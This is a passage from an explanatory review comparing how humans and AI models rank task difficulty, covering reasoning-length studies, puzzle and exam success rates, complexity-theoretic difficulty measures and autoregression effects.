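By themselves, these failures are weak evidence that work which is easy for people is hard for AI. Epoch chose tasks that its own staff can do and dropped one that a model had mastered, so the remaining tasks are more likely to show a difference between people and AI. Its staff are also specialists who can do tasks that most people would struggle with, such as planning an AI experiment. Comparing tasks within the October test is more useful. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement, which supports Narayanan's distinction.

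If quick and accurate feedback makes a task easier for AI, how hard the task is for people may matter little. A computer can check both a game of tic-tac-toe and a proof in Lean, but the game is trivial for people and the proof can be extremely hard. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would then depend heavily on which tasks are sampled.

### What a fair sample would require

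A researcher can't draw tasks at random from all possible tasks, because there is no natural way to list them. For example, there are 100 ways to add two single digits and about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to multiply two ten-digit numbers. Long multiplication gets far more weight than simple addition if each calculation counts as a task, but the two get equal weight if each type of calculation counts once. Narayanan says there are endless tasks in the two groups he thinks researchers ignore, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the other two groups are endless as well.

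A narrower set of tasks, such as those in paid work, is easier to study. Economists often use O\*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in each occupation. GovAI's *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* explains that in many studies, researchers ask experts which of these tasks AI could affect. This method covers much of the economy with little effort, but it measures expert opinion rather than how often AI succeeds at the tasks.

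It is difficult to list every task in even one field. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and asks readers to report any that are missing. Some test makers don't aim for broad coverage. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. This selection may suit their aim of tracking the best models, but it can't show how difficulty compares across the economy.

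A list of paid work would also leave out many of the tasks that Narayanan says researchers ignore. It would include few tasks that nobody can do, such as reading an undeciphered script, and few that are too trivial to pay anyone to do.

In a fair test, researchers would fix the list of tasks and each task's weight without looking at how well AI does. They would then draw tasks at random and keep even those that everyone passes or everyone fails. A specified group of people and a specified set of models would attempt the same tasks, with enough answers per task to measure difficulty reliably. The researchers would also give each model's date, because a task can become easy for AI within months.

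The result of even a fair test would apply only to the tasks on its list and the weights given to them. Weighting tasks by waking hours would favour seeing, walking and talking, while weighting them by wages would favour the work of lawyers and programmers. Even if both samples were random, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI systems could be positively correlated in one and negatively correlated in the other.

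## The view that people and models largely share one ordering

Some problems look hard for any solver. A fifty-step calculation offers more chances to go wrong than a five-step one, a puzzle with many conditions takes more memory, and few solvers of any kind will know an obscure fact.

Suppose a person gets each step of a calculation right 98% of the time, and a model 99.5% of the time. If neither corrects its mistakes, the person finishes a five-step calculation correctly 90% of the time and a fifty-step one 36% of the time. The model's figures are 98% and 78%. The model is better at both calculations, but the longer one is harder for the person and the model alike.

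Another reason for language models to resemble people is that they learn from text people wrote. A word that rarely appears in print is unfamiliar to both people and models. *The Shared Word* offers some evidence of this, using puzzles that each give three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. *Advocaat*, for example, is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. Answers that appear more often in a large collection of Dutch news were easier for both people (rank correlation 0.34) and models (0.45). Answers whose Wikipedia pages get more views were also easier for both people (0.28) and models (0.25).

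These arguments apply only when solvers work through similar steps or learn from similar material. A pocket calculator does fifty additions as reliably as five, and people don't learn to pick up a cup by reading. So the case for a shared ordering is strongest for language models on written problems, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from that setting.

### Thinking time and the length of a model's reasoning

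The best-known evidence compares effort rather than success, using reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In November 2025, the MIT neuroscientists Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in the journal PNAS. They gave people and models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond, and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each model's written reasoning.

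The study had seven tasks. In one, ARC, the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reused the other six and listed the number of problems and participants for each. The table combines the two arithmetic tasks, one in digits and one in words.

| Task | What the solver does | Problems | Participants |
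|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Works out sums in digits or in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | Draws deductions from statements such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 |
| Logic (ALE) | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Infers a relation from others, as in "A is taller than B, B is taller than C" | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short scenarios | 144 | 58 |

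Problems that took people longer also drew longer reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the main model studied. De Varda (2025) gives the average correlation within a task as 0.57, and Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, reports values from 0.34 to 0.89 for individual tasks. The correlation was 0.92 when the researchers pooled single problems from all seven tasks, and 0.97 when they compared the tasks' averages. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most for both people and the model, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

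The 0.97 rests on only seven points, but a standard approximation still puts its 95% confidence interval at about 0.8 to nearly 1. Most of the 0.92 comes from differences between tasks, since an ARC puzzle takes anyone much longer than a sum, so it overstates how closely people and the model agree about problems within a task. If the differences between tasks make up the same share of the variation for people and for the model, the three correlations imply that the share is about seven-eighths. The pooled correlation would then be about 0.85 even if people and the model didn't agree at all about which problems within a task were harder.

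For individual problems, 0.57 is therefore the more useful figure. The correlation is clearly positive, but human response times account for only about a third of the variation in reasoning length within a typical task.

### Do longer problems explain the match?

A long problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to write about, so the two measures could agree even if neither reflects difficulty much. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested this with 160 questions about very short stories. Each question gives the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right answer is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in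 front of everyone.

The 120 participants each answered 40 questions. People took longer on longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67. After Arthur removed the effect of question length, human time still correlated with the length of the model's reasoning for all seven reasoning models, at between 0.23 and 0.55. The best of these models accounted for about 35% of the variation in human times that any predictor could explain, given the noise in those times.

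Some of the lower correlations come from noise on the model's side. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.41 on a single run with no randomness in its choice of words, which rose to 0.55 when Arthur allowed some randomness and averaged 25 runs. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had the lowest correlation, 0.20, when asked to think step by step. This did not differ reliably from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so it isn't clear how much the match depends on training in reasoning.

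Arithmetic allows a more direct check. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, two numbers against three, one digit against two, and sums without carrying against sums with it. Adding a number or a digit makes a problem longer, but carrying doesn't (27 + 15 is as long as 21 + 14). People were slower when they had to carry in sums written in digits, but not reliably slower when the sums were in words. The larger of the two models, GPT-OSS-120B, also wrote reliably more text when it had to carry in sums written in digits. The smaller one didn't show this clearly. The carrying effect is small and appears in one kind of problem, but problem length can't explain it.

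In their main experiment, Hu and Wang tested whether the match changes when a model reasons more or less. They ran both models at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks. The average correlation with human time stayed between 0.51 and 0.52, and the correlation across task averages at about 0.89. They conclude that models learn during training how much reasoning to give each problem, and that the effort setting only caps the total.

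The experiment can't really support that conclusion, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. In arithmetic it made practically no difference. Hu and Wang say in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative in that case. Their statistical tests for an effect of effort were also inconclusive. The experiment does show that the correlation reappears in two more models.

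In a letter to PNAS that Hu and Wang discuss, Ivan Vankov and colleagues object that models write at length even about 2 + 2, which suggests a learned habit of wordiness instead of effort suited to the problem. Marin Dujmović argues that similar behaviour doesn't show similar methods, just as birds and cars may both speed up or slow down for unrelated reasons. Both points matter more for theories of thinking than for difficulty orderings, which can agree whatever the cause. Even if models wrote more about the problems people find harder only out of habit, reasoning length would still be a useful guide to human difficulty.

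Not every kind of training preserves this pattern. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examined distilled models, which learn by copying the written reasoning of a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length had an average correlation of 0.64 with human time, but the average was 0.34 for models distilled from it. This is some evidence against the idea that models share our ordering simply because they imitate text, since the distilled models imitated a model that matched people well.

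The match also depends on the task. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), participants rated how likely various conclusions were. The length of the models' reasoning had a rank correlation of up to 0.50 with the spread of people's ratings, a sign of uncertainty or disagreement, but of at most 0.25 with their response times.

### A task with no right answers

Davidson extended the comparison to content moderation, where people can reasonably disagree. He showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson controlled the difficulty in advance by varying the slurs in the posts. If one post contains a racist slur and the other contains none, the choice is quick. If both contain the same slur, the person or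 model has to weigh other features, such as the topic or the replies.

People took 31% longer when both posts had the same kind of language, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. The posts had the same format and similar lengths, so reading time can't explain much of this. This is good evidence that the same change makes a problem more demanding for both people and models.

The size of the correlation depended almost entirely on how Davidson grouped the decisions.

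| What Davidson compared | Correlation for the six models | Highest correlation possible given the noise in human times |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the same slurs, topics and user identities (about six pairs each) | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Groups with the same slurs and topics | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| The 28 combinations of slurs | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

For single decisions, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.19. Only one person judged each pair, and one person's response time also reflects reading speed and distraction. Davidson estimates that even a predictor capturing the separate effect of every feature he varied would reach only about 0.26. Averaging removes much of the noise, but it doesn't automatically produce a high correlation. When he grouped pairs at random, the correlation stayed at 0.14 to 0.19.

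The results are strong evidence that people and models agree about which combinations of slurs make decisions hard, but weaker evidence that they agree about individual pairs. Even the smallest groups differ from each other in their slurs, so the slurs alone may explain the agreement across those groups. People and models could still disagree about which of two pairs with the same combination of slurs is harder.

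### Effort and failure

All these studies measure effort, but a long sum can take a long time without causing many mistakes. Nobody can fail Davidson's task, because it has no correct answer. The problems are also short, so the results don't show whether hours of human working time are a good scale for AI capability.

In models, very long reasoning can be a sign of failure. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people know or believe, errors cluster among the longest responses, most clearly in the hardest of three tests. On the Dutch puzzles, for example, when GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, two OpenAI models, ran out of tokens without answering, they had mostly been repeatedly considering the same few candidate words. A high token count can therefore mean either that a model worked through a demanding problem or that it got stuck.

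Success rates avoid this ambiguity, and Arthur measured these too. Across the 160 story questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that did, after he removed the effect of length. People were right on 82.5% of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of those it got wrong. About 30 people answered each question, so the human success rates are fairly reliable. This is some of the best evidence for a shared ordering of individual items.

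Part of the agreement may come from faulty questions. With two options, 47.8% is about what guessing would give. People may have found these questions extremely hard, but we'd expect a similar score if both explanations were about equally good or the answer key were sometimes wrong. People and models would then get the same questions wrong even though the questions aren't difficult in any useful sense.

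The same problem affects the category-level correlation of 0.52 in *HUME*. One or two people did each task, on about 20 to 50 examples. They scored only 45.8% at labeling the emotion in a message, because messages such as "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous" have no obvious single label. Tasks like this lower the scores of both people and models, which raises the correlation.

Even at this level, the agreement is limited. People scored highest on reranking (sorting documents by relevance to a query), averaging 88.3% compared with 79.1% on classification. GPT-5 did better on classification (78.9%) than on reranking (75.1%). People and GPT-5 both did worst at rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. The three kinds of task also use different scoring formulas, so some of the correlation may reflect the formulas rather than the tasks.

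### Puzzles that nobody solved

*The Shared Word* compares success on individual puzzles whose answers are much less ambiguous. The table groups the paper's 200 puzzles by how many of the three people who tried each one solved it, and gives four models' success rates for each group.

| Model | No one correct (43 puzzles) | One correct (47) | Two correct (53) | All three correct (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
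| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |

For the three stronger models, success rises steadily with the number of people who solved the puzzle. Mistral 7B solves so few puzzles that there is little ordering to measure.

Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single reason for its success. They think Sol is better at coming up with possible words and checking them against the clues. The result mainly shows that Sol is better at the task, not that people and Sol find different things hard. Sol still failed nearly six times as often on the puzzles that all three people missed (27.5%) as on those that all three solved (4.7%).

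Three attempts are also too few to show that a puzzle is nearly impossible for people. If 30% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, three people would all miss it about a third of the time. Some of the 43 puzzles are probably only moderately hard, which makes the agreement look weaker than it is.

The agreement is still far from complete. Sol fails about 22 puzzles on average, and about 12 of those are among the 43 that none of the three people solved. At least one person solved each of the other 10 or so. Checking Sol's answers to only those 43 puzzles would therefore miss nearly half of its mistakes.

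## The view that a task is hard only for a given solver

On the view that difficulty is relative to a solver, a task can be hard for a ten-year-old, for GPT-4 or for a pocket calculator, but it isn't hard or easy in itself. People usually talk as if difficulty belonged to the task, as when they say that long division is hard and 2 + 3 is easy. If difficulty is relative to the solver, people and models might still rank tasks in the same order, but their agreement would be a fact about those particular solvers, and the next model might rank the tasks differently.

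To refute this view, someone would have to define a measure of difficulty that ranks tasks without referring to who attempts them. Computer scientists have several candidate measures.

### Computational complexity

Computational complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. The theory ranks families of items, such as all multiplications, by how fast the work grows. It can't rank single items, because a program can store the answer to any one of them.

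In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2015) compares the divisions 6/3 and 1252/626. Both equal 2, so a program that always prints "2" solves either one immediately, even though the second looks harder. They differ in difficulty only when the same program must also solve many other divisions.

The difference in difficulty between solvers depends on the method each one uses. People find 13528/13528 easy because they know that any nonzero number divided by itself is 1, but a program without that shortcut has to do the whole division.

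Two programs can also do the same task and have trouble with different items. Researchers showed a dolphin two panels of dots and rewarded it for choosing the panel with fewer. For a program that counts the dots, all pairs of panels are about equally easy. Hernández-Orallo also tried a program that picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer points land on a dot. It was right 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, and 57.5% with one. But the dots vary in size, and three large dots cover more area than eight dots half as wide. The second program will tend to choose wrongly on that pair, and using more points makes that mistake more likely.

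### Levin's measure

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, does apply to single items. It considers every program that produces a given answer and takes the lowest total of two costs:

Kt = minimum of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

Suppose one program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, and another is 30 bits long and runs for 32 steps. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives 20 + 10 = 30 and 30 + 5 = 35, so the first has the lower total. The logarithm makes the total reflect the number of steps in a blind search. Someone who tried every program, shortest first, would go through about 2²⁰ of them before finding the 20-bit program. At 1,024 steps each, that is about 2³⁰ steps.

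In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), Hernández-Orallo describes using the measure to grade letter series like those in intelligence tests. The series "aaaaaaa" has a shorter program than "aacaeag", which puts an a between each of the letters a, c, e and g. He argues that difficulty depends on the complexity of the solution, not of the task's description. For instance, a request for the factors of a large number fits on one line, but finding them takes much more work.

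His 2015 paper extends this to tasks in general, and his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* develops the approach further. He adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, and defines a task's difficulty as the smallest such sum for any program that does the task acceptably well. To get the difficulty of a single item, he finds the program with the smallest sum for each level of acceptable error, and then takes the one with the smallest sum that solves the item. For the dots, these programs might be one that always chooses the left panel, then one that samples points, then one that counts. An item is hard if the short, fast programs that work for most other items fail on it.

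Oddly, this definition counts every pair with fewer dots on the left as extremely easy, because the crudest program happens to get it right. Hernández-Orallo doesn't present any of his formulas as final.

*Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* builds on another way of dealing with stored answers, the measure of instance complexity defined by Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe. The instance complexity of a yes-or-no question is the length of the shortest program that answers it correctly within a time limit and never answers any other question in the family wrongly, though it may reply "don't know" to those. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, a program that always prints "yes" doesn't qualify, but "if the number is 7919, print yes, otherwise print don't know" does. An item's instance complexity therefore can't be much greater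 than the length of its shortest description, so short items all count as fairly easy.

All these measures have the same weakness, because a program's length depends on the language it uses. Division takes one symbol in a language that has a command for it, and many lines in a language that doesn't. The usual reply is that any general-purpose language can run another's programs with the help of a translator. Changing the language therefore adds at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every item. (The translator also slows the program down, which adds a little to the logarithm.)

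This constant is negligible for very complex items, but it can determine the whole order of small ones. If each translator is 1,000 bits long, two items are certain to keep their order in both languages only if their program lengths differ by more than 2,000 bits, and two sums on the same exam will differ by far less than that.

People and computers differ in this way. Finding a cat is almost a built-in command for a person, whose visual system already does most of the processing, while a computer has circuits for multiplication. Choosing the reference machine is therefore close to choosing the solver. The measures are also hard to use in practice. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) discusses results on how hard they are to compute or estimate.

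### Definitions that name the solver

Other definitions are explicit about which solvers they apply to. IRT difficulty applies to the population whose answers were used to estimate it. Instance hardness, which Michael Smith, Tony Martinez and Christophe Giraud-Carrier introduced in machine learning, applies to a chosen set of learning algorithms. An item's hardness is 1 minus the average probability that those algorithms give to the right answer. If three algorithms give it 90%, 60% and 30%, the item's hardness is 0.4. Replacing the third algorithm with one that gives 90% lowers the hardness to 0.2, although the item is the same.

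Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, begin with encrypted text. An encrypted film review still contains all the information needed to tell whether the critic liked the film, since anyone with the key could recover it. But a model that can't decrypt the review can't use that information. Their measure therefore counts only the information that a given family of models, called V, can use.

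To apply it to a single item, they train the model twice. One version learns from the inputs and the answers. The other sees only the answers, so all it can learn is how common each one is. The item's pointwise usable information (PVI), in bits, is:

PVI = log₂(probability of the right answer, given the input) − log₂(probability of the right answer, without the input)

A higher PVI means an easier item. Zero means the input didn't help, and a negative value means the model would have done better without it. The table shows two invented items for two model families. There are three equally common answers, so without the input each family assigns the correct answer a probability of 1/3.

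| Item | Family A's probability, given the input | PVI for A | Family B's probability, given the input | PVI for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.43 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 20% | −0.74 | 80% | 1.26 |

Which of two items is easier can depend on the model family, and how often this happens depends on the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared models by their PVI values, which measure how easy an item is for a given model. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, the correlations between different models' values were above 0.80. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, they were 0.40 to 0.65. All the models were small, but the CoLA result shows that difficulty can vary a good deal even between language models.

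An item can also have a low PVI because its label is wrong. One of the hardest CoLA items is "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset labels ungrammatical. Its PVI is −3.5, meaning that seeing the sentence cut the model's probability for that label to about an eleventh of what it had been. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the hardest items in both datasets were mislabeled.

PVI originally required training the model on the task. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) extends it to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

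### Improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (September 2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tried to predict what would be hard for language models from how the models are trained. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of Internet text, a task known as autoregression. The researchers expected models to do worse when the right answer was improbable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

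One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable version of each by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, and a very improbable one by shuffling most of the words. Decoding takes the same steps for each letter in all three versions, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of the shuffled ones. It also did worse on improbable answers in other tasks. Its accuracy at putting a reversed list of words back in order was 97% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was improbable.

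The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right is how well a message fits the code, and the second is how probable the message is as text. For a perfect decoder, only one message fits, so its probability as text doesn't matter. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly. Suppose it gives the right word, "owl", a fit of 0.9 and the wrong word, "own", a fit of 0.1, but "own" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Then "own" comes out about 11 times as probable as "owl". When the researchers changed the bridge sentence to end in "owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". With a shift of 10, which it had barely learned, it sometimes ignored the code and produced a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

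Counting gave similar results. The researchers asked GPT-4 to count lists of 1 to 100 letters. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how often the correct number appears in web text, and 0.76 with its size (both are absolute values). Because small numbers are also common, the researchers separately compared common numbers with rarer ones no more than two away. The models still did better on the common numbers. For example, they were better at counting 100 letters than 59, although counting 100 takes more steps.

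How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32%, a task that appears in web text about 150 times less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which appear at similar rates.

These experiments show that the number of steps in a task doesn't determine how hard it is for a language model. They don't show how much models and people differ in which tasks they find harder, because the researchers didn't test people. The researchers suspect that people are also sensitive to probability, though less so, and would probably make the "owl" mistake too.

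### Reasoning models and newer tests

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first models with special training in reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. The preview did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

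Task frequency mattered less than before. The preview model could form a word from the second letters of a list of words almost as reliably as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), though it used far more tokens for the second letters. When every word in a list began with "i", which makes sorting harder, the model again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, it decoded all 25 texts made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. When asked to write out a table of letter substitutions before answering, it always produced a correct table, but it got only 6% of the nonsense texts right across encoding and decoding at that shift.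 GPT-4o knew the substitutions but couldn't reliably apply them to unfamiliar strings.

The evidence on later reasoning models is less direct. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models, including DeepSeek-R1, made many mistakes with names when decrypting text. This fits the explanation, because names are often improbable strings, but it isn't a controlled comparison. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) found that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 possible shifts, so how common a shift is can have had little effect. But they used only highly probable words, so their result can't show whether improbable answers are still harder.

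*BrainBench* (2026) suggests that a related problem persists outside ciphers. One of its questions is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. People usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40% on questions with a hidden physical constraint of this kind. The paper's explanation, that models follow the usual pattern even when the right answer is an exception, is plausible. But the questions are brainteasers built around such exceptions, so the score doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

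McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting a model run code might remove the effect. A short program shifts letters without regard to what they spell, so it decodes nonsense as easily as English. A model that can run such a program is in effect a different solver, and different messages are hard for it.

### Measures that ignore the task

In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, published in January 2026, Toborek and colleagues sort measures of difficulty into four groups by whose difficulty each one measures and whether it takes the task into account.

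| | Ignores the task | Depends on the task |
|---|---|---|
| People | Sentence length, word rarity, readability, the age at which people learn the words | Disagreement among annotators |
| Models | Perplexity (how unexpected the text is to a model) | Confidence, correctness and error during training |

Most correlations among the human measures that ignore the task were below 0.5, and many were below 0.2. The main exceptions were sentence length with grammatical complexity (0.71) and the age at which people learn the words with readability (−0.58). Perplexity and the surface features were practically unrelated to annotators' disagreement and to the models' difficulty in learning an item. These last two measures were related only to each other.

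The result for perplexity is compatible with *Embers of Autoregression*, because perplexity measures how improbable the input is, and McCoy and colleagues had predicted that this would matter less than the probability of the answer. When GPT-4 encoded text instead of decoding it, input probability had a smaller effect (21% accuracy for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones), and on three other tasks it had no reliable effect. In the four-quadrant study, the answer is always one of the same three labels, so its probability can't vary much.

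The link between annotators and models is some evidence for a shared ordering of difficulty. But Toborek and colleagues think the disagreement probably comes mostly from ambiguous items, so people and models may share trouble with unclear questions more than with demanding ones. The models tested, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were also small and old.

### Limits on every solver

The best defence of intrinsic difficulty is that some limits apply to any physical solver. No solver can store the answers to everything, even though a program can store the answer to one item. A table of all the products of two ten-digit numbers would need roughly 650 exabytes, at eight bytes per answer. A solver that has to answer a random item from a large enough family must therefore do some work, and mathematicians can sometimes prove how much. For example, any solver that sorts cards by comparing two at a time needs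 at least 22 comparisons for ten cards in the worst case, and at least 525 for a hundred.

Some tasks are out of reach for both people and current models. Trying every possible 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses per second would take more than ten trillion years, and nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss. These tasks will also be hard for any future model that has no other way to get the answer.

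But limits that apply to all solvers rank few of the tasks that people ordinarily compare. They make guessing a 128-bit key harder than guessing a four-digit PIN for everyone, but they don't determine whether multiplying ten-digit numbers is harder than finding a cat. A phone can do the multiplication almost instantly and a person can find the cat at a glance, so neither task is near such a limit.

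Even within one family of tasks, the minimum work each task requires doesn't determine which ones a solver fails first, as GPT-4's counting showed. Many of the supposed limits are also unproven. For example, no one has proved that a fast method for solving every NP-complete problem is impossible. Most exam questions, photographs and puzzles are far below any known limit, so only testing people and models on the same items can show whether they find the same ones hard.

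## Do exam and language questions rank the same way for people and models?

Exams are convenient for comparing people with models because exam boards already record how many students answer each question correctly. But it is easy to confuse how hard a question is for people, how hard it is for a model, and how hard the model predicts it will be for people. Suppose 30% of students solve a chemistry problem, while a chatbot solves it every time and predicts that 80% of students will solve it. The chatbot is better than students at this problem but overestimates how many of them can solve it. To learn whether the problems that are hard for students are also hard for the chatbot, we'd have to compare their success rates over many problems.

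### Labels instead of students' results

The largest study of this kind, which Kordi and colleagues first posted in November 2025, includes thousands of models but no students. They estimated IRT difficulties from a public leaderboard and compared them with labels such as school grade and answer length. Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The table gives the highest ones and some of the negative ones.

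| Test set | Questions | Label | Rank correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | Answer length | −0.13 |
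| MMLU-Pro | Expert-level multiple choice | Answer length | −0.28 |

On ARC, a set of school science questions, grade level and expert ratings had weak positive correlations with difficulty for models. On MMLU-Pro, whether a question was at high school or college level had almost no relation to its difficulty for models.

Noise in the difficulty estimates for models can't explain the low values. When the researchers repeated the estimates with a random quarter of the models, the new orderings correlated with the originals at 0.998 or higher. Two newer models not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions that were harder for the older models.

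The difficulty labels are the weak point of this comparison. Answer length probably measures different things in different datasets, since MATH answers come with worked solutions, while an MMLU-Pro answer is one of up to ten options. The MATH questions also all come from that dataset's hardest level, which narrows the range of difficulty. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth for models, and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 got it wrong. The question seems easy for people and hard for models, but its grade level doesn't show how many third-graders would get it right.

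Some difficulty labels do follow people's results closely. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, along with the competitors' scores. Experts had rated the problems 7, 8 or 9 on a ten-point difficulty scale, and the correlation between these ratings and human scores had a magnitude of 0.80. The average accuracy of six language models, however, stayed about the same across the three levels.

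A narrow range of difficulty isn't enough to explain this, because the same three levels made a large difference to people. A more serious limitation is that the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and a model that can solve few problems at level 7 can't do much worse at level 9. On two sets with a wider range of competition problems, some features of the models' solutions, such as how unlikely their least likely word was, correlated moderately with expert levels, at about 0.35 to 0.40. Helzerman and colleagues therefore have good evidence that these models didn't share people's ordering of the hardest problems, but not that they differed from people over the whole range.

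### Exams that students actually took

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used question difficulties measured in field tests with students. They gave 21 models the questions from four exams and used one-parameter IRT to estimate how hard each question was for the models. Separately, they showed each model the questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find each question.

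| Exam | Questions | Difficulty for models and for students | Models' guesses and difficulty for students (average) | Questions that at least 90% of models solved | The same, for the third hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
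| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The first two columns of decimals are rank correlations. All four correlations between difficulty for models and difficulty for students are positive, but none is strong. On the English and SAT exams, nearly all the models solved a much smaller share of the questions that students found hardest than of easier ones.

The medical result is the weakest evidence of the four. More than 300 students answered each question, so the human results are reliable, but the questions were too easy for the models. On three-quarters of them, at most two of the 21 models failed. That leaves very little difference in difficulty to rank, so the 0.13 can't show whether models that did poorly on the exam would miss the same questions as students.

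Li and colleagues also counted the questions that students found easy but most models got wrong. These made up at most 1.3% of the easiest third of questions on any exam, and two exams had none, even though the 21 models included some weak ones from 2023. So the disagreement on these exams comes almost entirely from models solving many questions that students find hard.

### What models think students will find hard

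The models were poor at guessing how hard students would find the questions, and better models didn't always guess better. GPT-4.1's guesses had the highest average correlation with students' results, 0.44. GPT-5 answered more of the questions correctly, but its guesses reached only 0.34. The models' guesses clustered towards the easy end of the scale, so they barely separated moderately hard questions from very hard ones.

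Telling a model to act as a weak student had little effect, typically changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging its guesses over several such roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. The researchers attribute the increase to the averaging of random errors, not to successful imitation of students.

Li and colleagues write that how hard questions are for models matches how hard they are for students even less well than the models' guesses about difficulty do. This holds only when compared with the models that guess better. Over the four exams, the average correlation with students' difficulty is 0.28 for both the models' guesses and their actual difficulty.

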